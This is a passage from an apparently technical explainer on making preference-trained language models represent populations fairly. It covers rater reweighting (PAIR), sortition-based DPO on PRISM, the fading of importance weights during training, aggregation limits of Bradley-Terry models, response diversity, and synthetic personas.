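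To test the method, Eckman and colleagues started from 3,000 English tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and for hate speech. They took 12 labels per tweet, and $p_i$ is the share of those 12 that called tweet $i$ offensive. They then invented a population that is half type A and half type B. A type A rater calls the tweet offensive with probability $p_i - \beta$ and a type B rater with probability $p_i + \beta$, cut off at 0 and 1. The bias $\beta$ ran from 0.05 to 0.30. Simulated raters of the two types supplied the labels for four training sets:

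| Training set | Labels per tweet | From type A | From type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 12 | 6 | 3, each used twice |

Ignoring the cut-offs, the smaller unbalanced set understates the population's rate of offensive labels by $\beta/3$ and the larger one by $\beta/2$, or 10 and 15 percentage points at the strongest bias. Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, as a classifier on each set. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, and averaged the results of five runs.

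For offensive language, PAIR restored the model's average prediction. With the unbalanced sets, the gap between the average predicted probability and the average share of people calling a tweet offensive grew with $\beta$. With the adjusted set, the gap stayed about as small as with the representative set. F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, barely differed between the four sets. This is expected, because F1 depends only on yes-or-no decisions. If $p_i$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the rate is 70% in the population and 60% in the larger unbalanced set, so a classifier with a 50% threshold makes the same decision either way.

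The calibration result is narrower than the first version of the paper suggested. That version described the measure as the average error on each tweet, but Narjes Tahaei noticed that the calculation compared the two averages across all tweets. In the corrected version, Eckman and colleagues renamed the measure and added results for the error on each tweet. These resemble the F1 results. The errors grow with $\beta$, and PAIR brings no comparable benefit. PAIR therefore helps a developer estimate what share of a platform's posts the public would find offensive, but it may not improve decisions about particular posts.

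PAIR did not clearly improve calibration or F1 for hate speech. Only 16.7% of the original labels were positive, so the cut-off at zero distorted the simulation. For a tweet that no real rater called hateful, with $\beta$ at 0.2, simulated type A raters still never say yes, while type B raters say yes 20% of the time. The simulated population's rate is therefore 10% instead of zero. Over much of the range of $\beta$, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration score, which suggests that it no longer worked as a benchmark.

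Eckman and colleagues then repeated the training on only the ambiguous tweets, those with $p_i$ between 0.4 and 0.6, where the cut-offs don't apply. There were 267 such tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech. On both tasks, the adjusted and representative sets now gave similar calibration, which was better than that of the unbalanced sets. For hate speech, their F1 also appeared better. These datasets are small, and the researchers drew each one only once.

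The biggest limitation is that the raters' biases were simulated. Raters differed only because of their group membership, so weighting by group was certain to correct the labels. The experiment therefore tests whether corrected labels lead to a corrected model, and for the average prediction they do. It can't show how much PAIR would help with real raters, whose demographics often explain little of how they judge.

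### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana and colleagues used real raters and sortition, a method from politics in which citizens are selected by lot. Ireland used it for the citizens' assemblies that preceded its legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers, which usually has too many graduates. To get a balanced panel from this pool, organisers set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include between 19 and 21 women.

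Many different panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the selection algorithm determines who has a real chance of serving. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that an earlier algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest selection probability as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, assigns each a probability, and draws the final panel at random using those probabilities. In ten real cases, the volunteer least likely to be selected under LEXIMIN had between 26% and 65% of the chance that an equal lottery would have given.

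Sana and colleagues ran this lottery on PRISM's raters, with quotas on seven attributes set to match US adults. The panel had 145 members, and no category with a quota missed its target by more than 4.4 percentage points. They used the lottery in two ways:

- Hard Panel trains only on the raters in one panel drawn from the lottery, who supplied 5,737 preference pairs.
- Soft Panel keeps all 1,394 raters who had usable pairs, 57,750 pairs in total, and weights each rater by their probability of being drawn.

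Hard Panel is also a kind of weighting. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as reweighting in which rejected examples have a weight of zero.

Both schemes also stop prolific raters from dominating, a risk that Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates with academic reviewers. Sana and colleagues first average the DPO loss over each rater's own pairs, which gives $L_i$ for rater $i$. With $\pi_i$ for the rater's probability of being drawn, the Soft Panel objective is

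$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

### Why Soft Panel multiplies by a probability

Classical inverse-probability weighting divides by a person's chance of getting from the population into the pool, while Soft Panel multiplies by their chance of getting from the pool onto the panel. People from groups that rarely join the pool need a high chance of selection for the panel to fill their quota, so multiplying by that chance also gives them more weight.

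In the 980/20 example, a representative panel of 50 has 40 A members and 10 B members:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the pool | 0.1225% | 0.01% |
| Classical weight, relative to A | 1 | 12.25 |
| Chance of getting from the pool onto the panel | 40 / 980 ≈ 4.1% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Soft Panel weight, relative to A | 1 | 12.25 |
| Chance of getting from the population onto the panel | 0.005% | 0.005% |

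Dividing by the panel probability would give B raters about a twelfth of an A rater's weight and make the skew worse. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, made the link explicit with an algorithm that selects each volunteer with a probability nearly proportional to $1/q_i$, where $q_i$ is that person's probability of volunteering.

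LEXIMIN makes the probabilities as equal as the quotas permit rather than estimating $q_i$, so with several overlapping attributes its weights only approximate the classical ones. Like raking, it matches only the totals for each attribute.

Soft Panel applies its weights to the loss and then divides by the total weight in each batch to keep the size of the updates steady. This weakens the correction when batches are small, and in a batch with only one pair, the weight cancels out. In the 980/20 example, with batches of 32, group B would get about 16% of the influence on average instead of 20%. PRISM's weights may be less extreme, in which case the correction would weaken less.

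### Results on PRISM

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the two schemes with unweighted training on all of PRISM, with training on part of PRISM's census-matched US sample, and with the starting model before DPO. Every training run had 3,538 updates, so training repeated the small datasets many more times than the large ones.

The standard for comparison was a constitution of 75 clauses on how an AI should behave, which about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in earlier work by Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and all five models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers in a random order each time. The table gives the results for the largest models. The last column shows how many of the other four models each model beat,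 on average, per ranking.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Models beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, Soft Panel beat unweighted training 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and Hard Panel beat it 61.8% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training was greatest at the largest size.

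Comparing Soft Panel with unweighted training is the closest thing here to a clean test of weighting, because both use the same pairs for the same number of passes. Soft Panel's lead is very small, at two points above the 50% expected by chance, and the demographic weights may not account for all of it. Soft Panel gives every rater's pairs the same total influence before weighting, and the unweighted baseline, as Sana and colleagues describe it, does not. Part of the gain could therefore come from reducing the influence of a few raters who contributed many pairs. The judge also slightly favored the longer of two answers, which won 53.7% of the time, a bigger effect than Soft Panel's lead.

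### Does representativeness explain Hard Panel's lead?

Sana and colleagues concluded in their preprint that it is better to enforce representativeness when collecting preferences than to correct for a lack of it afterwards. Their experiment doesn't support this, because both schemes are corrections made after collection. PRISM's participants had finished their conversations before anyone drew a panel from them, and Hard Panel added no new participants.

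The paper's own mathematics also makes the conclusion doubtful. For a given panel $S$ with $k$ members, the Hard Panel objective is the average of $L_i$ over those members. Rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, so averaging over all the panels that the lottery could produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$$

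The last step holds because the probabilities add up to $k$. On average, Hard Panel and Soft Panel have exactly the same target mix of raters, so Hard Panel's ten-point difference in win rate can't come from a more representative target. Most of it must come from something about this particular panel or from training on a small dataset.

Chance is one possible explanation, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. Their confidence intervals come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they show how consistently GPT-5.2 preferred these particular models, but not how a model trained on a different 145 people would have done.

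Repetition is another possible explanation. Among the four trained models, the ones with less data did better, and training went through Hard Panel's pairs about 20 times instead of twice. Repetition helps in some settings. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on worked solutions to reasoning problems with a fixed number of updates. Going through 1,600 examples 32 times gave an average accuracy of 39% on three hard tests, against 17% for going through 51,200 examples once. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfit. Neither study used DPO or preference data, so they only make this explanation plausible.

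Sana and colleagues partly checked for this. Hard Panel had changed the model's parameters more than unweighted training had, so they retrained it with 2,200 updates to equalise the change. The models ranked in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps. But 2,200 updates still take the model through the panel's pairs about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained for the same number of updates on data from 145 raters drawn at random without quotas. If it did as well as Hard Panel, representativeness would not explain the result. None of the five models compared was trained this way.

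The panel's make-up raises a further doubt. Its quotas matched US adults, but only 56 of the 145 members were in PRISM's US study, while 27 were in the British one and most of the others lived elsewhere. Sana and colleagues allowed this to make the quotas easier to fill, so a British or Chilean rater of the right age and religion could stand in for an American one. If closeness to the US public produced good scores on an American constitution, the model trained on PRISM's US sample should have had the advantage, but it lost to Hard Panel 57.6% to 42.4%. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN may cover rare combinations of attributes better than a fixed sample, which is possible but untested.

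*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is more cautious. Its abstract reports the same order on PRISM, with Hard Panel first and Soft Panel ahead of unweighted training, but gives no revised win rates. The researchers added a second preference dataset and tests of different panel sizes and weighting functions. They now call sortition-based correction "useful but dataset-dependent" and find that Soft Panel is more competitive when drawing a panel would discard a lot of higher-quality data. The abstract no longer includes the claim about the collection stage.

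A developer with a dataset like PRISM has weak evidence that weighting raters helps slightly, and stronger evidence that training on one small panel raised scores, though nobody has established why. Whether recruiting a representative panel works better than weighting a skewed one is still an open question, and testing it would require recruiting a representative panel.

### Web text without author records

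These methods don't work on pretraining text. A web page rarely comes with its author's age, religion or education, so a developer has no cells or pool shares from which to compute weights. The developer does know each page's language and the site it came from, and can change the mix of languages and sites.

The imbalance between languages is enormous. Li and colleagues report that the multilingual C4 corpus, a large collection of web text, has 2,733 billion tokens (word fragments) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. The usual remedy is temperature sampling, which draws language $i$, with $|D_i|$ tokens, with probability

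$$p_i = \frac{|D_i|^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j |D_j|^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, each language's share of the training text matches its share of the corpus. Higher temperatures bring the shares closer together. Google used a temperature of about 3.33 for its multilingual model mT5, which gave English 5.67% of the training text and Swahili 0.5%. This reduced the ratio of English to Swahili from 2,733 to about 11. A training run of a trillion tokens would use all the Swahili text five times and about 2% of the English text.

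Small languages can be given only so much extra weight, because their text has to be repeated and the model eventually overfits it. Li and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it partway through. In a test on translation from English into eight languages, this raised the smallest languages' scores by 3.1 points over sampling in natural proportions, and lowered the largest languages' scores by 0.2. The scores are on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. *XDoGE* (2025) instead evaluates the model repeatedly during training to find language weights that give small languages more repetitions without degrading the model.

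These methods aim to make a model more competent. DoReMi, another well-known one, trains a small model first and raises the share of the sources on which that model lags furthest behind a reference model. How hard a source is to predict is not a reliable sign of whether its writers are under-represented. A developer could instead set the shares by population, for instance by each language's number of speakers, and a model trained on more Swahili will probably pick up more of what Swahili writers care about. But weighting by language alone leaves the balance within the Swahili text unchanged. If young city-dwellers wrote nine-tenths of it, they still account for nine-tenths afterwards. Some of the text may also be translated from English, and giving that part more weight adds to the influence of people who wrote in English.

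Changing the mix of sources has the same problem. If a survey showed that people over 60 wrote 10% of the text on a forum and 40% of a newspaper's letters page, a developer could mix the two equally to reach 25%, but the older people on the forum would still have to resemble older people in general. The share in a mix of whole sources also always falls between the shares in those sources, so no mix of these two could exceed 40%.

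## Why a representative rater pool can still give an unrepresentative model

A trained model can favour some people's values over others' even if the developer recruits a rater pool that matches the target population, or computes weights that correct a skewed pool exactly. The weights may lose their effect during training. The Bradley-Terry model also gives strong preferences less influence than their strength warrants. Pooling judgements without recording who made them limits what any weights can achieve, and raters can only choose among the responses they see.

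### Weights that fade during training

Weights matter when a model can't fit every example exactly. A straight line can't pass through three scattered points, so giving one of them more weight pulls the line towards it. But a line through two points fits both perfectly, whatever their weights. Similarly, a large neural network trained on a small dataset often has enough parameters to fit every example.

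In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, a higher weight on dogs made the network label more images as dogs. This effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data, and for most weights the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

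The shape of the loss explains why. Let $m$ be the margin by which a model gets an example right. In DPO, this is $\beta$ times the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Once $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 10 changes it to

$$10\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 10)} \approx e^{-(m-2.3)}$$

The weighted example therefore needs a margin 2.3 larger to reach the same loss. That difference is large when margins are around 5. But training keeps widening the margins, because larger margins always reduce the loss a little further, and at a margin of 100 an extra 2.3 hardly matters.

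*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a linear model can get every training example right, training approaches the same dividing line between the classes however the examples are weighted. The weights affect only the speed. The approach can be slow, because the paper's bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

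Copying examples, as PAIR does, does not protect against this. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that duplicating some of the points in two sets does not move the line that separates the sets with the widest margin.

Xu and colleagues show that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data where the model can't fit every judgement, however long training runs. In preference data, this happens when raters disagree about the same two responses. If the weighted votes split 62 to 38, the best-fitting probability stays at 62%. But in PRISM only one person judged each prompt, so a large enough model could in principle fit every judgement.

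DPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model may not prevent this. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Azar and colleagues showing that DPO tends to override the penalty and treat the preferred response as certain to win.

### Ways to make weights last

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of reweighting. The penalty limits how far the margins can grow, so fitting the data again requires trade-offs between examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. But with L2, the strength of the demographic correction depends on the strength of the penalty, and developers can't use population figures to decide how strong the penalty should be.

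A developer can also stop training while the weights still have an effect. Held-out loss is the usual signal for when to stop, but it works badly for DPO. In the experiments in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the model with the lowest held-out loss was not the one whose responses won most often. Stopping early may therefore reduce quality somewhat.

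Wang and colleagues changed the loss so that for large margins it falls like $1/m$ instead of $e^{-m}$. Since $10/m = 1/(m/10)$, an example with a weight of 10 needs ten times the margin to reach the same loss as an example with a weight of 1, and this ratio does not shrink as the margins grow. On image datasets, models trained with their loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than models trained with the usual loss and weights. But in the simplified case they analysed, the best weight was roughly the cube of the ordinary one, so a developer could not use census weights directly.

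Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Ramesh and colleagues also use, replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, so the margins don't grow forever. But if a model reaches the target gap on every pair, the loss is zero whatever the weights, so IPO alone would not preserve their effect. A developer could instead give each pair its own $\beta$, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) proves is not equivalent to weighting the loss. Because $\beta$ multiplies the margin, its effect should not fade in the same way, though a developer would need a *smaller* $\beta$ to set a wider target gap for under-represented raters.

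Training fewer parameters helps too. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained on imbalanced data. Weighting still works there, but the weight has to be larger than the plain ratio of group sizes. To give two classes equal error rates in their simplified model, the smaller class needs a weight of

$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

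Here $\pi$ is the smaller class's share of the data, $r$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and $\delta$ is the number of parameters per example. With a share of 20% and one parameter for every five examples, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. If $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no finite weight is enough. If the smaller class makes up 2% of the data, the data would need more than 25 examples per parameter.

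### Tests on preference data

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that weighting the training comparisons can affect a preference model. The researchers trained a small Bradley-Terry reward model on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. To choose the weights, they calculated how changing each one would alter the trained model's loss on a separate set of 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. They also stopped training early. On new comparisons of this kind, the weights reduced the loss by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted model's loss was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

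Weights can clearly have a large effect in this setting. But Driss and colleagues tuned theirs to improve the final model, so the tuning could compensate for any fading of that effect. Survey weights are calculated from population shares, without this tuning.

Ramesh and colleagues ran a closer test of DPO with group weights, though on a toy problem. They fitted a four-parameter model to 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size left the worse-served group with a higher loss than their own method did, especially when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Their method raises a group's weight during training whenever its accumulated loss is high. It aims to help the worst-served group rather than match the population. Fading would hardly arise in a test this small. Their larger test used survey answers from five countries and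 a model with 2 billion parameters. It compared IPO with and without the adaptive weights but did not include fixed weights.

None of these experiments tracks the effect of survey weights over many passes of DPO on a large model. Fading probably does not explain why weighting helped so little in Sana and colleagues' experiment, since they trained their Soft Panel model on its data only twice. Fading would be a more serious concern for a developer who trained on a small weighted dataset twenty times.

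### Strong preferences count for less

Even if the weights last, a preference pair records which response someone chose but not how much they cared. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, a response gives 70% of people 1 more unit of value and 30% of people 4 fewer units. The pool matches the population exactly, so every rater has a weight of 1.

| | 70% of raters | 30% of raters | Everyone |
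|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value | +1 | −4 | −0.5 on average |
| Chance of preferring the response | 73.1% | 1.8% | 51.7% |

The overall approval rate is $0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517$. The pooled fit therefore gives the response a reward advantage of $\ln(0.517/0.483)$, or about 0.07, even though the response makes people worse off on average. If the minority lost 400 units instead of 4, approval would fall only to 0.512, because the most a rater can do is reject the response every time.

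Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive how much influence each rater loses. Describe each response by a list of numerical features, such as how formal or how religious it is, and let $d$ be the difference between the features of two responses. Rater $i$ has a list of values $v_i$ that says how much each feature matters to them, and prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(v_i \cdot d)$. Training looks for one list $\hat v$ for everybody. At the best fit, its predictions match the raters' choices on average across the comparisons, in the sense that

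$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma(\hat v \cdot d)\, d\big] = \mathbb{E}_d\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma(v_i \cdot d)\, d\Big]$$

Now suppose that $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Integration by parts, in a form known as Stein's lemma, gives $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(v \cdot d)\, d] = \Sigma\, v\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(v \cdot d)]$ for any $v$. Applying this to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

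$$\hat v \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(v_i \cdot d)\big]$$

The pooled fit is thus a weighted average of the raters' values, with weights that nobody chose. The slope $\sigma'(z)$ equals $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is the variance of the rater's choice. It is 0.25 for an undecided rater, 0.197 for one who picks a response 73.1% of the time, and 0.018 for one who picks it 1.8% of the time. Raters with firm views therefore get less weight. The difference in weight is smaller than these figures suggest, because $w_i$ is an average over many comparisons, and some are close even for raters with firm views. With a single feature whose differences follow a standard normal distribution, a rater with $v = 1$ gets about 2.3 times the weight of one with $v = 4$.

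Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants to represent. Aouad and colleagues aim for the highest average utility, a standard economists often use. Someone who believes in one person, one vote could reply that 70% of people prefer the response, so the model is right to favour it. The developer still has to choose between these standards after applying demographic weights.

To fix this, Aouad and colleagues propose counting only whether the model ranks each pair of responses as the rater did, ignoring the size of the predicted difference. The model then follows the majority on each pair. They prove that this gives the same ranking as average utility if people's values are spread symmetrically around the mean, because two responses with equal average utility then split the vote evenly, and any advantage in average utility wins a response more than half the votes. A simple count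 provides no useful gradient for training, so in practice they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it as training proceeds.

A test of the method used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the preferences. The angle between the fitted values and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons ranked wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when that assumption fails.

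But a rule that follows the majority would not help in the 70/30 example. The values there are lopsided, and 51.7% of judgements favour the response, so the rule would favour it too. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no method can, in general, recover average utility from pooled choices. Getting this example right takes more information, such as who made each choice.

### What pooling without identities rules out

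If the developer knows which raters belong to the 70% and which to the 30%, they can fit each group separately, get reward differences of +1 and −4, and average these by population share to get the correct −0.5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this correction a developer could achieve just by changing the weights in an ordinary pooled fit.

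Let $d_z$ be the feature difference for comparison $z$, and let $\pi(n \mid z)$ be the share of the weight on that comparison that goes to rater $n$. A pooled fit reproduces the data exactly if its values $\hat v$ satisfy

$$\sigma(\hat v \cdot d_z) = \sum_n \pi(n \mid z)\, \sigma(v_n \cdot d_z) \quad \text{for every comparison } z$$

If the developer can choose a different set of weights for every comparison, the right-hand side can take any value between the lowest and the highest rater's probability, because the developer can mix those two raters in any proportion. The developer can therefore attain any model whose reward difference on each comparison lies between the most extreme raters' differences. Any weighted average of the raters' values meets this condition, so the developer can reach whichever average they think is fair.

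In an anonymous pool where everyone contributes equally to every comparison, the right-hand side is a fixed number for each $z$. At most one model can then match the data exactly, leaving aside features that the comparisons never test. Choosing different comparisons does not make any other model an exact match. Ordinary survey weights give each rater one fixed weight for the whole dataset, so each set of weights also allows at most one exact fit, which need not be the weighted average of people's values.

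The table shows why one weight per rater is not enough. It adds a second comparison to the 70/30 example and gives the share of the weight the larger group would need for the fit to equal average utility.

| Change in value for the 70% | Change in value for the 30% | Average | Approval rate needed | Weight share needed for the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 50.4% |
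| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 59.9% | 71.4% |

The group makes up 70% of the population, but it needs about half the weight on one comparison and slightly more than 70% on the other.

The result shows what is possible, but it isn't a practical method. To calculate the shares in the table, the developer must already know each group's preferences, which training was supposed to find. The result also assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features. Richer features make this more plausible, but if some raters care about a quality that no feature captures, no set of weights will recover it. When no model fits the data exactly, which is likely with many comparisons, training finds the closest fit. That fit depends on which comparisons are chosen, so anonymous pooling is less rigid in practice than the theorem alone implies.

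The practical fix is to record who made each judgement, estimate each person's or group's values separately, and combine the estimates with weights chosen openly. This needs much more data per rater. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, far too few to estimate one person's values on hundreds of features. Estimating by group is easier, but it works only if the raters who disagree tend to fall into different groups. If the 30% who lose 4 units are spread evenly across ages, regions and religions, fitting each of those groups separately will give the same 51.7% every time.

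Giving strong preferences their full influence also gives raters an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even in ordinary pooled training, a rater can gain by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. Counting only the direction of each person's preference removes that incentive but discards the information about strength that the 70/30 example requires.

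### Values that no response expresses

Making the rater pool representative helps only if the responses differ in ways that matter to the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious rater can only choose the better secular reply. Giving that rater ten times the weight amplifies a preference about tone or length, but the ratings still don't record the rater's preference about faith.

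To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel or writing advice, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three responses to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. They focused on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to individual self-expression.

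In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales. The researchers then collected responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. GPT-4o classified the responses, with an accuracy of 80% to 91% on examples with known labels.

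Taking several responses from a model did not solve the problem. On average, a set of four included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not reliably help either, since different wording can still express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could overcome this. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose whichever response was closer to a particular value, such as tradition. This is like giving all the weight to raters who care only about that value, which is the most that reweighting could do. Even so, when GPT-4o judged which model's responses were closer to the value, models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat their starting models only about half the time. The result was similar for DPO and the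 other fine-tuning methods.

Changing the responses worked. The researchers asked one model to write all four responses together, instead of drawing each separately, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, and the share with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, which still left 40% without one. Models fine-tuned on the new responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values from the new responses, but not that people with traditional values would recognise the results as their own views.

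Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three responses written together and one default response. The raters came through a data-labelling platform, so the full pool is not representative, but it includes subsets, totalling 2,215 people, that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

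The dataset also makes the earlier problems easier to study. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a model can't satisfy all of them and reweighting should still have an effect. Each judgement is linked to a rater, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, over three times as many as in PRISM. But choosing one of four responses still doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers it. Raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, and those explanations may give some indication of strength.

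A varied set of responses can still produce an unbalanced result if some of them are overrepresented by similar responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated raters with different tastes. In the original data, descriptions about romance received the highest fitted reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art received the highest reward, although the raters' tastes had not changed. When the fit gave near-copies less weight, adding them barely changed the rewards. A developer may therefore need to weight the responses as well as the raters.

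## How synthetic preference data is made for missing groups

Weighting can't make a dataset represent groups that are absent or almost absent from it. Agarwal and colleagues count one participant from Brazil in PRISM, one from Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe. Synthetic augmentation instead uses a language model, called the generator, to write preference data on behalf of the missing groups.

The generator can produce preferences from a persona (a description of an invented person) or from a real person's survey answers. The source affects how much it has to infer.

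| Source of content | What comes from real people | What the generator has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A persona invented by a model | Web text | Who the person is and what they value |
| A persona with attributes drawn from official statistics | How age, sex, education, occupation and so on are distributed | What the person values |
| A real person's survey answers | That person's background and answers | How the answers apply to a new situation, and the reasons behind them |

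### Personas invented by a model

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes PersonaHub, a collection of about a billion personas. The researchers showed a language model passages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, the model suggested a paediatric nurse for a guideline on giving injections to children. Some people, such as children and beggars, are hard to find this way because they have little presence on the web. To include them, the researchers asked the model who would be in a close relationship with each persona, such as a chronically ill child for the nurse, and repeated this six times. They then deleted near-duplicates, which left 1,015,863,523 descriptions, most of them a sentence or two long.

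PersonaHub was a way to get variety. A model tends to repeat itself when asked a thousand times for a maths problem, but it produces different problems when asked to write for a chemist, then a removal driver, then a musician. PersonaHub is much less suitable as a sample of humanity. Deleting near-duplicate persona descriptions removes information about how common each kind of person is, so a rare hobbyist may count as much as millions of farmers. The descriptions also mostly cover jobs and interests, so a model generating a paediatric nurse's views on divorce can rely only on what it has learned about nurses.

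Researchers have nevertheless used these personas as survey respondents. In *Polypersona*, Dash, Karri and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,568 answers that 433 personas gave to 82 questions on subjects such as health care, finance and social issues. They say their method should complement real respondents, not replace them.

### Personas drawn from official statistics

Official statistics can at least get the mix of people roughly right. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection uses them in a process that Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, break into four steps:

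1. A program draws a score for each of five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. Every persona's scores come from the same bell curve, and each score becomes a short description, for instance of someone who prefers routine.
2. A statistical model built from census tables and similar records draws the persona's age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place of residence together, so that the combination is realistic.
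3. A language model reads all this and writes the persona's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A second request to a language model produces nine descriptions of the persona, for example as a worker, a patient and a traveller.

Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that by August 2026 the persona collection had ten regional datasets, covering places with about 2.4 billion people. They also report that a language model without the census data failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States. NVIDIA uses the personas to add variety to its training data for general chat, tool use and safety.

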